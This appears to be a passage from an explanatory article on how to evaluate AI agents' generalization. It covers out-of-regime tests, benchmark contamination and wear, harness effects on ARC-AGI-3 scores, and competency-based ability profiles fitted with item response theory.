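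Averages over such tests can mislead. According to *RageVLA* (2026), strong models collapse under only two of the five kinds of change in *LIBERO-PRO*, moved objects and new tasks, so their overall average is much higher than their scores on those two. The number of trials also limits precision. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the official procedure as 20 trials on each of 10 tasks for each kind of change. Hoeffding's margin for 200 independent trials is 9.6 points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 90% to zero but too large to rank models that score within a few points of each other. The sample size for a claim about tasks in general is only 10, because repeated trials don't add new tasks.

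*RageVLA* also presents a model trained with objects at random positions and orientations. As objects move farther from their usual places, its success falls far more slowly than that of π0.5, a leading model, so the moved-object tasks are unlikely to be simply impossible. Changing the object positions in the model's input also changes its behaviour in the original layouts, so it evidently uses them. However, position is no longer outside the training regime. The paper reports taking no layout, object pair or instruction from *LIBERO-PRO*, so the test cases are still new, but success on them shows that a model can learn to handle moved objects by training on them, not that a model trained on fixed positions would cope.

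The same ambiguity affects scores on *LIBERO-Plus*. *LoopVLA* (2026) describes the official procedure as testing without extra training, but *ROCKET* (2026) points out that the benchmark also supplies many new demonstrations for training. A model trained on them may have seen every kind of change in the test, so its score isn't comparable with that of a model tested without extra training.

Later models do much better overall. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success on *LIBERO-Plus* and 98.2% on the original tasks. Success was 96.2% with changed starting poses for the robot and 91.2% with reworded instructions, but the paper acknowledges that its method alone does not solve viewpoint changes or large rearrangements of objects. A user who plans to move the camera should check the result for viewpoint changes, since the overall average is a poor guide to it.

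### What a failure or a pass supports

Before concluding that an agent learned the wrong rule, an evaluator should rule out simpler causes of failure. The format may be unfamiliar, as when Shintani's network failed at familiar sums in a three-digit layout. The evaluator can test for this by presenting old cases in the new format. The agent may lack information, which the evaluator can check by supplying it, as Cheng and colleagues did with the routes. The case may also be unsolvable, but one success by a person, a search program or another agent rules this out.

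If none of these explains the failure, the pattern of errors may show which rule the agent follows. For example, if a robot arm closes on the spot where the cup used to stand, this suggests that it memorized the movement. Wandering movements are harder to interpret.

Passing an out-of-regime test supports a claim only about the tested factor over the tested range. An agent that solves mazes with sides of 45 may still fail if the mazes contain loops, or if they are both larger and a different colour. A pass rules out only shortcuts that would have failed the test, so more successes in loop-free mazes, however large, add almost no evidence about how the agent handles loops.

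### How test sets wear out

Even a well-designed test becomes less informative as developers use it to choose between agents. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) reports an example from ALFRED, a benchmark in which an agent follows written instructions to do household tasks in simulated rooms. ALFRED has one set of unseen rooms for validation, which developers may use freely to compare designs, and another for the final test. The test solutions are private, and each account can submit results only once a week.

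The researchers used the unseen validation rooms to choose their model's architecture, number of layers and length of training. They then compared its success rate, in percent, with that of ABP, an existing model:

| Rooms | New model | ABP |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen, validation | 13.8 | 12.55 |
| Unseen, test | 8.57 | 15.43 |
| Seen in training, validation | 40.9 | 42.93 |
| Seen in training, test | 35.42 | 44.55 |

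The new model's lead of 1.25 points became a deficit of almost 7. The lead was weak evidence anyway, because success rates varied by about 3 points between copies of the same model trained from different seeds. Kim and colleagues suggest that their design choices had also overfitted to the look of the validation rooms. But the new model scored about 5 points lower on the test in familiar rooms too, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with new rooms.

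Selection alone can produce a loss of this size, as with the best of 20 saved maze agents. If ten models are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points above the models' true performance on average.

Out-of-regime tests can also become in-regime as training data changes, a problem random splits don't have. Once a benchmark shows that robot models fail when objects are moved, developers add examples with moved objects to the training data. This is a sensible way to improve a robot, but the benchmark no longer measures performance under a kind of change absent from training. A search for duplicated test cases may not reveal the problem, because developers can add such examples without copying any from the benchmark.

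Kim and colleagues recommend averaging over several variants of each model instead of comparing single runs. They also note that private test sets are harder to overfit but make it difficult to find out why a model failed. They suspect that many researchers who get a poor test result keep changing the model until the result improves and never publish the earlier failures.

A generator can replace test cases that models may have memorized, as Lžičař suggests for puzzles. But if developers have since added the tested factor to training, new cases of the same kind won't be out-of-regime either. The evaluator then needs a factor that nobody has yet designed for, and should keep it out of development until the final test.

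### Whether training data can determine the right extrapolation

A sceptic may object that out-of-regime tests are unfair in principle, because no finite set of data determines how to continue beyond it. Take the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule 2n continues it with 8. But the rule

2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

also gives 2, 4 and 6, whatever the value of c, and its fourth term is 8 + 6c, which can be any number at all. Similarly, nothing in SCAN's training data rules out a language in which "jump twice" means something irregular. An agent that gives an unexpected answer may have followed a rule that fits its training data perfectly.

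The objection is correct about the data, but an out-of-regime test measures the agent against the rule its designers intended. It tests whether the training data and the network's own tendencies led the agent to that rule. A robot that reaches for the wrong place is a problem for its owner, even if its behaviour was logically consistent with its training.

The objection does limit what we can conclude about the learning method from a failure. The CoinRun agent, for example, could not have learned from its original training levels that the designers meant "get the coin" and not "run right". Its failure justifies warning users and changing the training levels, but it isn't good evidence that the method learns badly. A failure is better evidence against the method when another learner succeeds with the same data and similar prior knowledge. In the poker study, both methods started from the same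 language model and the same five ranks, and training with explanations reduced the error on unseen ranks to about a third of the error from copying alone.

In some cases, the intended rule also doesn't specify what the agent should do. If a maze contains two goals and the designers never considered which one the agent should prefer, the agent's choice may be worth recording, but neither choice is correct. The evaluator has to ask the designers which goal the agent should prefer before scoring it.

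## Testing agents whose training data are unknown

Before running an out-of-regime test, an evaluator has to confirm that the tested factor was absent from training. For a game-playing agent, the evaluator can check the level generator's settings. For an agent built on a large pretrained language model, outsiders usually can't check, because the developer has not published the enormous collection of text used to train the model. A task that seems unusual to its author may have thousands of similar tasks in that collection.

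The agent under test consists of a model and a scaffold, also called a harness, which supplies the model's tools, turns its output into actions and controls how much it can still see of earlier steps. The policy being scored is the combination of the two, and test cases can leak into either part. The model may have trained on them, or the programmer who wrote the harness may have read them and built in the answers.

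Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, consider contamination one of the most pressing problems in evaluating such models. Every major language model they tested had detailed knowledge of standard test sets from Kaggle, the competition platform where they worked. They argue that evaluators should use test cases that are not too similar to anything the system has encountered, rather than aim for independent draws from the training distribution. But an outsider can't check this without the training examples, and even the developer has to decide how similar is too similar.

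### What to hold out for each claim

How different the test cases must be depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) distinguishes four levels of generality and states what a benchmark must hold out at each. The table applies these levels to an invented web-browsing agent. Its last column gives the paper's count of existing agent benchmarks with a suitable holdout.

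| Level | Claim | Hold out | Example test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | It can order goods from one shop's current website | Cases from the same distribution | New orders from the same catalogue | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | It can order goods online, even after a website changes | Cases from a different distribution | The same shop with a rearranged checkout | 3 of 6 |
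| Domain-general | It can do anything people do in a browser | Whole tasks | Renewing a library loan, after development on shopping and forums only | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | It can also work outside the browser | Whole domains | Steering a robot arm | 0 of 2 |

Kapoor and colleagues also accepted holdouts that designers had only announced, but 12 of the 17 benchmarks still failed. Seven of those 12 had no holdout and no stated plan for one. A random split is enough only for the first row of the table.

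Kapoor and colleagues' main example is WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit and GitLab. The leading agent at the time, STeP, completed 35.8% of the tasks, more than 10 percentage points ahead of the next agent. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. To open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the name to the web address. This works until the site changes its addresses. If each procedure has a 2% chance of breaking and a task needs 24 of them, the agent fails 38% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the design made sense for STeP's developers, who only wanted to solve tasks known in advance. But a buyer would be wrong to read the score as a claim from the second or third row.

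For an agent with a pretrained model, the evaluator also has to distinguish cases withheld from the harness developers from cases absent from the model's training data. Withholding all forum tasks from the developers would have exposed STeP's fixed procedures, but it would not have made forums new to the language model, whose training data may include millions of forum pages.

### Keeping cases out of the training data

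A private test set prevents a developer from copying the cases. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, relies on a hidden set for this reason. However, testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the cases there. Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked from that moment, which is strict but easy to apply. If nobody may reuse a test, though, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Sculley and colleagues would accept this and standardize the procedure for making new tests instead.

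Keeping test cases private also helps little when they closely resemble public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could exploit the resemblance. A model generates new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of repetitions, the generated puzzles cover the space so densely that the private ones differ little from those the model has trained on, even though no private puzzle has leaked.

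The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles use numbers for colours, and the model matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta even though the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on material about ARC-AGI, but weak evidence of dense coverage, since the model could have learned the code from the public puzzles alone.

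Tasks written after a model's training ended can't be in its training data. Evaluators need to know reliably when training ended, and they need new tasks for the next model, which may have trained on these. A new task may still be an old one with new names. New tasks may also be harder than the old ones, so a lower score on them does not prove that the model had memorized the old ones.

Evaluators can also alter known problems, for example by changing the story but keeping the same solution. A model that solves the original but fails the altered version probably relied on the wording. Success on both versions is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognized the original despite the new story.

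### How far a known lesson carries

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) address the problem of unknown training data by adding training data they know. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 64 recent competitive programming problems, then measured how much this helped with problems increasingly different from those 64. They compared training methods starting from the same model, so its earlier training can't explain differences between the methods' results.

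The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct programs, and, without any training, putting one of the 64 problems and its solution in the prompt. Memorizing the 64 problems more thoroughly might alone improve a method's results elsewhere, so they compared saved versions of the trained models that scored about the same on those problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved per attempt for the versions that scored near 70% on the original problems.

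| Test problem | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement | Example in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 64, in Python | 26 | 69 | 71 | 65 |
| The same problem, in C++ | 24 | 44 | 63 | 57 |
| The same task with a new story | 29 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| A different problem of the same type | 24 | 18 | 32 | 17 |
| A recent problem chosen without matching | 22 | 20 | 34 | 10 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the score on the original problems by 43 points but gave no gain when the story changed. The example in the prompt helped almost as much with a new story as with the original problem, because the solution still applied, but it hurt performance on problems that needed a different solution.

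Reinforcement learning helped at every distance, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as more efficient transfer. But the gain was 14 points on problems with a new story and 12 points on unmatched problems, so most of the 14-point gain may reflect a general improvement at writing programs rather than anything learned from the particular problems. The 38-point gain in C++ is a clearer sign of learning from particular problems.

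Each row has only 64 problems, so its score has a Hoeffding margin of 17 points as an estimate for all problems of that kind. Comparisons between methods on the same problems are more precise, but the 6-point loss after supervised fine-tuning could easily be noise. The average difficulty rating rises down the table, from 1706 for the original problems to 2076 for the unmatched ones, so gains over the untrained model are more informative than raw scores. The experiment covers one small model and one field, and measures only what the extra training added. It can't show how much of the untrained model's 26% came from problems it had already seen.

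### A worn-out benchmark

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, was for a time a standard measure of coding agents. An agent has to repair a reported fault, and automatic tests check the repair. OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark on 23 February 2026, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

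That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that repaired every fault properly might therefore score only about 84%, while one that remembered the published repairs could score higher. Near the top of the scale, a better score may indicate contamination. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September. OpenAI picked the problems that models failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up, so the audit does not show that most of the 500 problems are faulty.

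### Competitions

In a competition, many teams attempt a new task during a limited period, and the organisers score them on hidden data. Sculley and colleagues, whose employer runs such competitions, recommend them as a renewable source of new tests, run by people with long experience of catching cheats. They also acknowledge that competitions can go wrong. In one, teams had to find artificial "alien" signals that the organisers had added to real radio recordings. The program that made the signals stored numbers less precisely than the recordings did, and this tiny difference was enough to distinguish the signals from the recordings. In another, a few teams found a research paper that described the hidden earthquake data and included a graph of it.

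When teams submit programs that run offline, the organizers can keep the hidden test cases on their own machines. This excludes models available only through their developers' servers. Competitors also prepare for the contest, so a winning entry shows what people can build for a known type of task. Success by an agent that wasn't prepared for the task would be stronger evidence of generalization.

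### Environments new to everyone

Another approach is to build test environments that few or no people have used before. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced GauntletBench, which has 100 tasks in five professional web applications that earlier benchmarks had neglected, including a video editor, a circuit designer and a flight analyser. In June 2026, the best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people without expertise completed more than 80%.

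The human result shows that the tasks are possible, and the 60-point gap is far larger than the 14-point margin for 100 tasks. But the tasks require a lot of visual skill, including judging events over time and working in three dimensions. The agents may have failed because the applications were unfamiliar or because their visual skills are poor. Testing them on equally visual tasks in well-known applications would help to separate the two explanations. The scores also predate the models released that autumn.

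### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, takes the idea further with small computer games. In the earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to find the rule that turned one into the other. In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and acts one turn at a time. The player has at most five keys, an undo action and a way to select a cell, and is not told the rules or the goal.

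The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio and required every game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. It considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. The games rely on basic ideas about objects, space, physics and other agents, and use no letters, numbers, recognizable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Each game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

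There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and were deliberately designed with many mechanics that the public ones lack, so training on imitations of the public games should be less useful. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps the other 55 for competitions.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level without having seen the game before. The claim that humans solve 100% of the games refers to this criterion, so it doesn't mean that an average person would complete all of them.

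The score depends on how few actions an agent needs. For a completed level, it is

(h / a)²,

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and an unfinished level gets 0. The foundation caps the credit for beating the baseline and gives later levels more weight. A score of 62.7% could thus come from completing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or from efficient play on some levels and failure on others.

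The revised paper of April 2026 reports that the best model at the benchmark's release was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also stayed below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large rise.

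### Where the generalization lies

The standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The second harness, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns and compresses the record when it grows long. The two headline scores also came from runs with different amounts of reasoning. When both harnesses used the "high" reasoning setting, ARC Prize measured 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The effect of the harness at that setting is therefore 45 points, larger than the 37-point gap between the headline scores.

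A harness can raise a score by supplying a strategy that people worked out for particular games, which may not help on others. Before release, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. With one harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game. The researchers, rather than the model, had done much of the generalization in the successful game.

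ARC Prize says the provider adapter preserves what the model has already worked out but contains no strategy for the games, so the model still has to discover the rules itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect in July. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI kept its reasoning and compressed long histories. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the finding.

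This evidence suggests that the ability to learn a new game lies mostly in the model, and that the harness determines how much of that ability shows in the score. The lower score also depends on whether the model knows what to write down. The adapter is arguably closer to the conditions of the human players, who kept their own memories from turn to turn. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives every model the same memory arrangement. For users, the relevant score is the one from the harness they will run.

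The same holds outside games. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes an experiment in which Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 when new tools let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once. With so few attempts, the size of the effect is uncertain, but a difference this large would occur only about 3% of the time if the tools made no difference.

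Neither ARC-AGI-3 score shows how GPT-6 Astra acquired its ability. The official leaderboard is meant for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the games. ARC Prize tries to discount gains from such preparation, but it can't inspect a company's training data. A developer could have trained a model on thousands of invented games with hidden rules, and that model would be better prepared than the human players. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra had reached human-level general intelligence, and its co-founder Mike Knoop said that evidence for this was lacking, according to TNW.

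*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a short news report, gives the newest results, released on 4 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November, scored 70.3% on that harness and 100% with a provider adapter, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The adapter scores are now too close to the ceiling to rank these models. If the standard scores again come from 55 games, the margin of error for games of this kind in general is 18 points, so small differences between models may not hold on other games.

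Faisal also gives the winning score in the ARC-AGI-3 competition as 72.56%. This score should not be ranked with the commercial models' scores, because competitors had built their systems for these games. The runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms the date and the placings but does not mention the commercial models.

### Whether anything is still new to a pretrained model

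A sceptic could argue that out-of-regime tests have become impossible for these models, because their training data include nearly everything people write, so any test a designer can think of will resemble something in the data. Every success would then be in-distribution, and people would call it generalization only because they don't know what the data contain.

The early ARC-AGI-3 results count against the strongest form of this view. The best models scored below 1% on games that ordinary people could complete, even though the models had been trained on text about video games. They would probably have scored higher if broad training had made those games familiar in any useful way. OpenAI's experiment suggests that part of the failure may have been due to memory.

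A game can be new to an agent even when all its parts are familiar, because the parts can be combined in new ways. Suppose a designer has a list of 100 well-known game mechanics. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four of them and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. A developer who trains on millions of generated games could cover much of the four-mechanic space but very little of the six-mechanic space. A game with six mechanics is therefore out-of-regime in the same sense as "jump twice" was for a network that had seen "jump" only on its own. The intended solution is still clear, since the player has to find out how the parts interact.

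The sceptic can answer that a model trained on enough combinations learns how to combine, so new combinations no longer test whether it can handle something new. This may have happened between March and September. But such a model has learned something general about these games, which the test was meant to detect. The remaining disagreement is about how far the skill extends, which more games of the same kind can't settle. According to Faisal, the foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require an agent to create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

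## Competency-based evaluation

People care about ARC-AGI-3 scores mainly as evidence of whether a model can learn unfamiliar tasks in general. An agent's performance is its score on given cases. Evaluators use performance to infer competencies, which are underlying abilities, such as learning unfamiliar tasks, that help them explain and predict success across tasks.

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in particular situations. A tired speaker can garble a sentence without having forgotten the grammar. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) applied the distinction to machines, and Hu's 2026 article on model evaluation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science builds on it. Hu points out that a system can perform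 well without the competence being tested, or perform poorly despite having it.

A horse called Clever Hans is the classic case of passing a test without the ability being tested. In Germany in the early 1900s, he answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was watching for small changes of expression, which he used as a cue to stop tapping. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell uses the case to argue that evaluators should run control experiments to test for other strategies that could produce the same answers.

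The opposite error is to assume that an agent failed because it lacks an ability. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's early failure in one ARC-AGI-3 game had more to do with reasoning lost between turns than with being unable to work out the rules.

Some engineers instead use "competency" to mean a system's estimate of its own reliability. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a network that estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. A second model learned which conditions, such as darkness, were associated with large errors, and suggested an alternative when the network was likely to fail. This method is useful to the car's operator, but it predicts errors on one task and doesn't try to identify an ability that would carry over to others.

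### Construct validity

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. In an example from Hu's article, a researcher tests whether a model can do mathematics by asking for 1,000 products of three-digit numbers. A pocket calculator would get them all right, so a perfect score can't establish general mathematical ability.

A test can also contain the right kind of task and still produce a score that mostly reflects its mix of cases. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) imagine an agent that reaches a reward in 50 of 100 trials. If the evaluator adds 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent, and the agent solves them all, its success rate rises to 95%, although it navigates no better than before.

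In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) checked whether 20 language-model benchmarks measure what their designers said they measure. They rated each item's demands on 18 dimensions, which cover abilities, kinds of knowledge and other sources of difficulty. A good benchmark for one ability should demand little else (specificity) and include items at many levels of difficulty (sensitivity). Many of the 20 fell short on one or the other. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other dimensions, and three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

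Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web article about the same work, reports that a model can score above 90% on an undemanding "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a demanding one. This may explain some of the contradictory reports about whether language models can reason.

The audit is limited because the ratings describe what an item seems to require of someone who solves it as intended. A model can use a telltale word to answer an item that looks like a pure test of logic. Similarly, the questions put to the horse Clever Hans would have received a high rating for arithmetic, but he answered them by reading people's body language.

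### Fitting an ability profile

Competency-based evaluation tries to separate what an agent can do from the mix of cases in the test. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the demands that tasks of this kind make, such as navigation and memory.
2. Score each test item on every demand, using the item itself and not the agent's results.
3. Run the agent and fit one ability for each demand, choosing the values that best account for its successes and failures.
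4. Predict the agent's success on new tasks from their demands.
5. Run the new tasks and check the predictions.

A logistic formula links abilities to success. If θ is the agent's ability on one demand and d is the level of that demand in the task, the probability that the agent copes with it is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − d))).

An agent has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's demand, a 73% chance when its ability is one level higher, and a 12% chance when it is two levels lower. If a task needs several abilities and none can make up for a lack of another, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities for the separate abilities.

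Suppose an agent has an ability of 3 in navigation and 1 in memory. If a task demands 2 in navigation and 0 in memory, the agent exceeds each demand by one level, so its chance of success is 0.73 × 0.73, or about 53%. If the memory demand rises to 3 while the navigation demand stays at 2, the chance falls to 0.73 × 0.12, or about 9%.

The evaluator has to infer abilities from results. If every test task had demands of (2, 0), a success rate of 53% would fit the agent above and, equally well, an agent with nearly perfect navigation and a memory ability of 0.14. Tasks with demands of (5, 0) would distinguish them, because the first agent would solve about 9% and the second still about 53%. The test therefore has to vary the demands separately. It also needs enough tasks near the agent's limit, since tasks that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails give little information about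 where that limit is. With a single ability and this formula, 100 tasks that the agent solves half the time give an ability estimate with a standard error of 0.2 levels.

The predictions also depend on the formula. In the first task above, a memory demand of zero still cuts the chance of success by a quarter, which makes little sense if the task needs no memory. Multiplying each difference between ability and demand by 3 makes the curve steeper, which changes the first prediction from 53% to 91% and the second from 9% to 0.2%. If good navigation could make up for poor memory, the evaluator should add the two differences instead of multiplying the probabilities, which raises the prediction for the second task from 9% to 27%. The evaluator has to choose between these formulas by comparing their predictions with results on new tasks.

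The formula comes from item response theory, a method for scoring exams. Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation*, give a fuller form:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the item's difficulty, a is the steepness of the curve and c is the chance of guessing correctly. On a question with four options, c is 0.25, so a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time. Exam designers estimate a, b and c from the answers of a whole group. This has the advantage of exposing faulty items, because an item that weaker test-takers get right more often than stronger ones receives a negative a. But the estimates can shift whenever new test-takers join the group, and new AI systems appear all the time. Scoring demands from the tasks themselves avoids this problem, provided that somebody can score them correctly. It also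 gives more detail than a single difficulty rating, such as the five levels that Chen and colleagues used for mathematics problems, which can't show which ability an agent lacks.

### Instance features and measurement layouts

The Animal-AI Olympics, a competition first held in 2019, tested agents on 300 tasks in a simulated 3D arena, almost all adapted from research on animal cognition. Developers did not see the tasks until the competition was over. Burnell and colleagues reanalysed how 68 agents did on 99 of the simplest tasks, in which the agent only has to reach a reward in the open.

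Each task was described by its instance features, which are properties that might affect success. In theory, success should depend on the reward's size, its distance, and whether it is in front of the agent or behind it, but not on its colour or whether it is to the left or right. A grid for each agent showed its success rate at each combination of size and distance. Juohmaru and Sparklemotion had similar overall success rates but very different grids. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, so a user would know when to rely on it. Sparklemotion's failures looked random on the grid, but it did much better when the reward was on one side than on the other, so a supposedly irrelevant feature explained part of its behaviour.

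Burnell and colleagues also used the features to predict held-out results. Predictions from each agent's average success rate were wrong 33.6% of the time, compared with 20.6% for a decision tree given the agent and the three relevant features. This gap overstates the improvement, because the figures imply that the first method predicts success at random, with probability equal to the agent's average. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, such predictions are wrong 42% of the time, while always predicting success is wrong only 30% of the time. Mean squared error, which compares the two methods more fairly, fell by about an eighth, from 17.6% to 15.4%. The held-out results also came from the same competition, so they are weak evidence of how well the features would predict results on new kinds of task.

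Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, used such features to fit estimates of an agent's abilities. Their motivating example is an agent that has to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. If it fails, it may not understand that hidden objects still exist, may have forgotten which wall to go to, or may be unable to get there. If the same agent does well on tasks that demand only navigation and on tasks that demand only memory, the first explanation becomes the most likely.

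To make this inference precise, they use a measurement layout, a diagram that specifies how the features of a task and the properties of the agent combine to affect success. Their layout for Animal-AI describes every agent by its navigation ability, visual ability, preference for left or right, and a noise level for unexplained variation. The chance of reaching the reward rises with navigation ability and falls with distance, and the chance of seeing it rises with visual ability and falls as the reward gets smaller. The layout multiplies the two chances, because an agent that can't see the reward can't use its navigation ability to reach it, and then allows for noise. The researchers start with weak assumptions about the ability values and update them using the agent's results in 69 tasks. The result is a best estimate and a range for each ability, so an evaluator can see when an ability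 is still uncertain after the tests.

The two abilities rose together across the 68 agents, but mid-ranked agents differed noticeably in which was stronger. An agent that succeeded 99% of the time reached the maximum on both scales, which shows only that the test contained nothing hard enough for it.

### General scales for language models

Features such as the distance to a reward apply only to one kind of task, whereas Zhou and colleagues designed 18 scales to fit any task in text form. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty. One of these two, atypicality, rates how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet, to guard against memorized answers. The other, volume, reflects how long the item would take a competent person. For example, an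 item that is marked correct only if ten easy additions are all right is harder than a single addition, though it requires no more skill at arithmetic. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of these ten-addition items.

Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". The researchers meant the levels to be comparable across scales, and used the rule of thumb that about one person in 10 can solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and so on. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in the 20 benchmarks, following the written instructions. Five people rated a sample of the items, and their agreed ratings matched GPT-4o's well, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. But all five co-wrote the paper, so people outside the project might agree less.

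The researchers then tested 15 language models on all the items. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items where no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding many copies of the hardest science items would lower its average score from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3.

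To test whether the ratings predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) for each language model. The forest used an item's 18 ratings and the chance of guessing the answer to predict the probability that the language model would succeed. They compared it with two predictors that work from the text of the question, one using standard numerical representations of its words and the other a fine-tuned language model.

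The table gives the average AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is a better measure than accuracy here because OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, solved 84% of the items, so always predicting success for it would be right 84% of the time.

| Items held out from the predictor | Demand ratings | Word representations | Fine-tuned language model |
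|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On random items, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model. Their advantage appeared only when the researchers held out whole tasks or benchmarks, so a random split would have hidden the main reason to prefer them. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of only about 1 percentage point on random items and 4 on new benchmarks.

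These results are good evidence that the ratings capture something general about what makes text questions hard. The results support the ability profiles less directly, because the random forest learned from the ratings, not the fitted abilities. Zhou and colleagues say comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands can also predict success, but they recommend the random forest.

The held-out benchmarks were new to the predictor, but the language models may have seen them in training. Predictions also worsened most on new benchmarks for some of the strongest models. For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on random items to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, which matters more now that models are much stronger than o1.

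*Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft's article puts the method's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 is a different metric and comes from random items.

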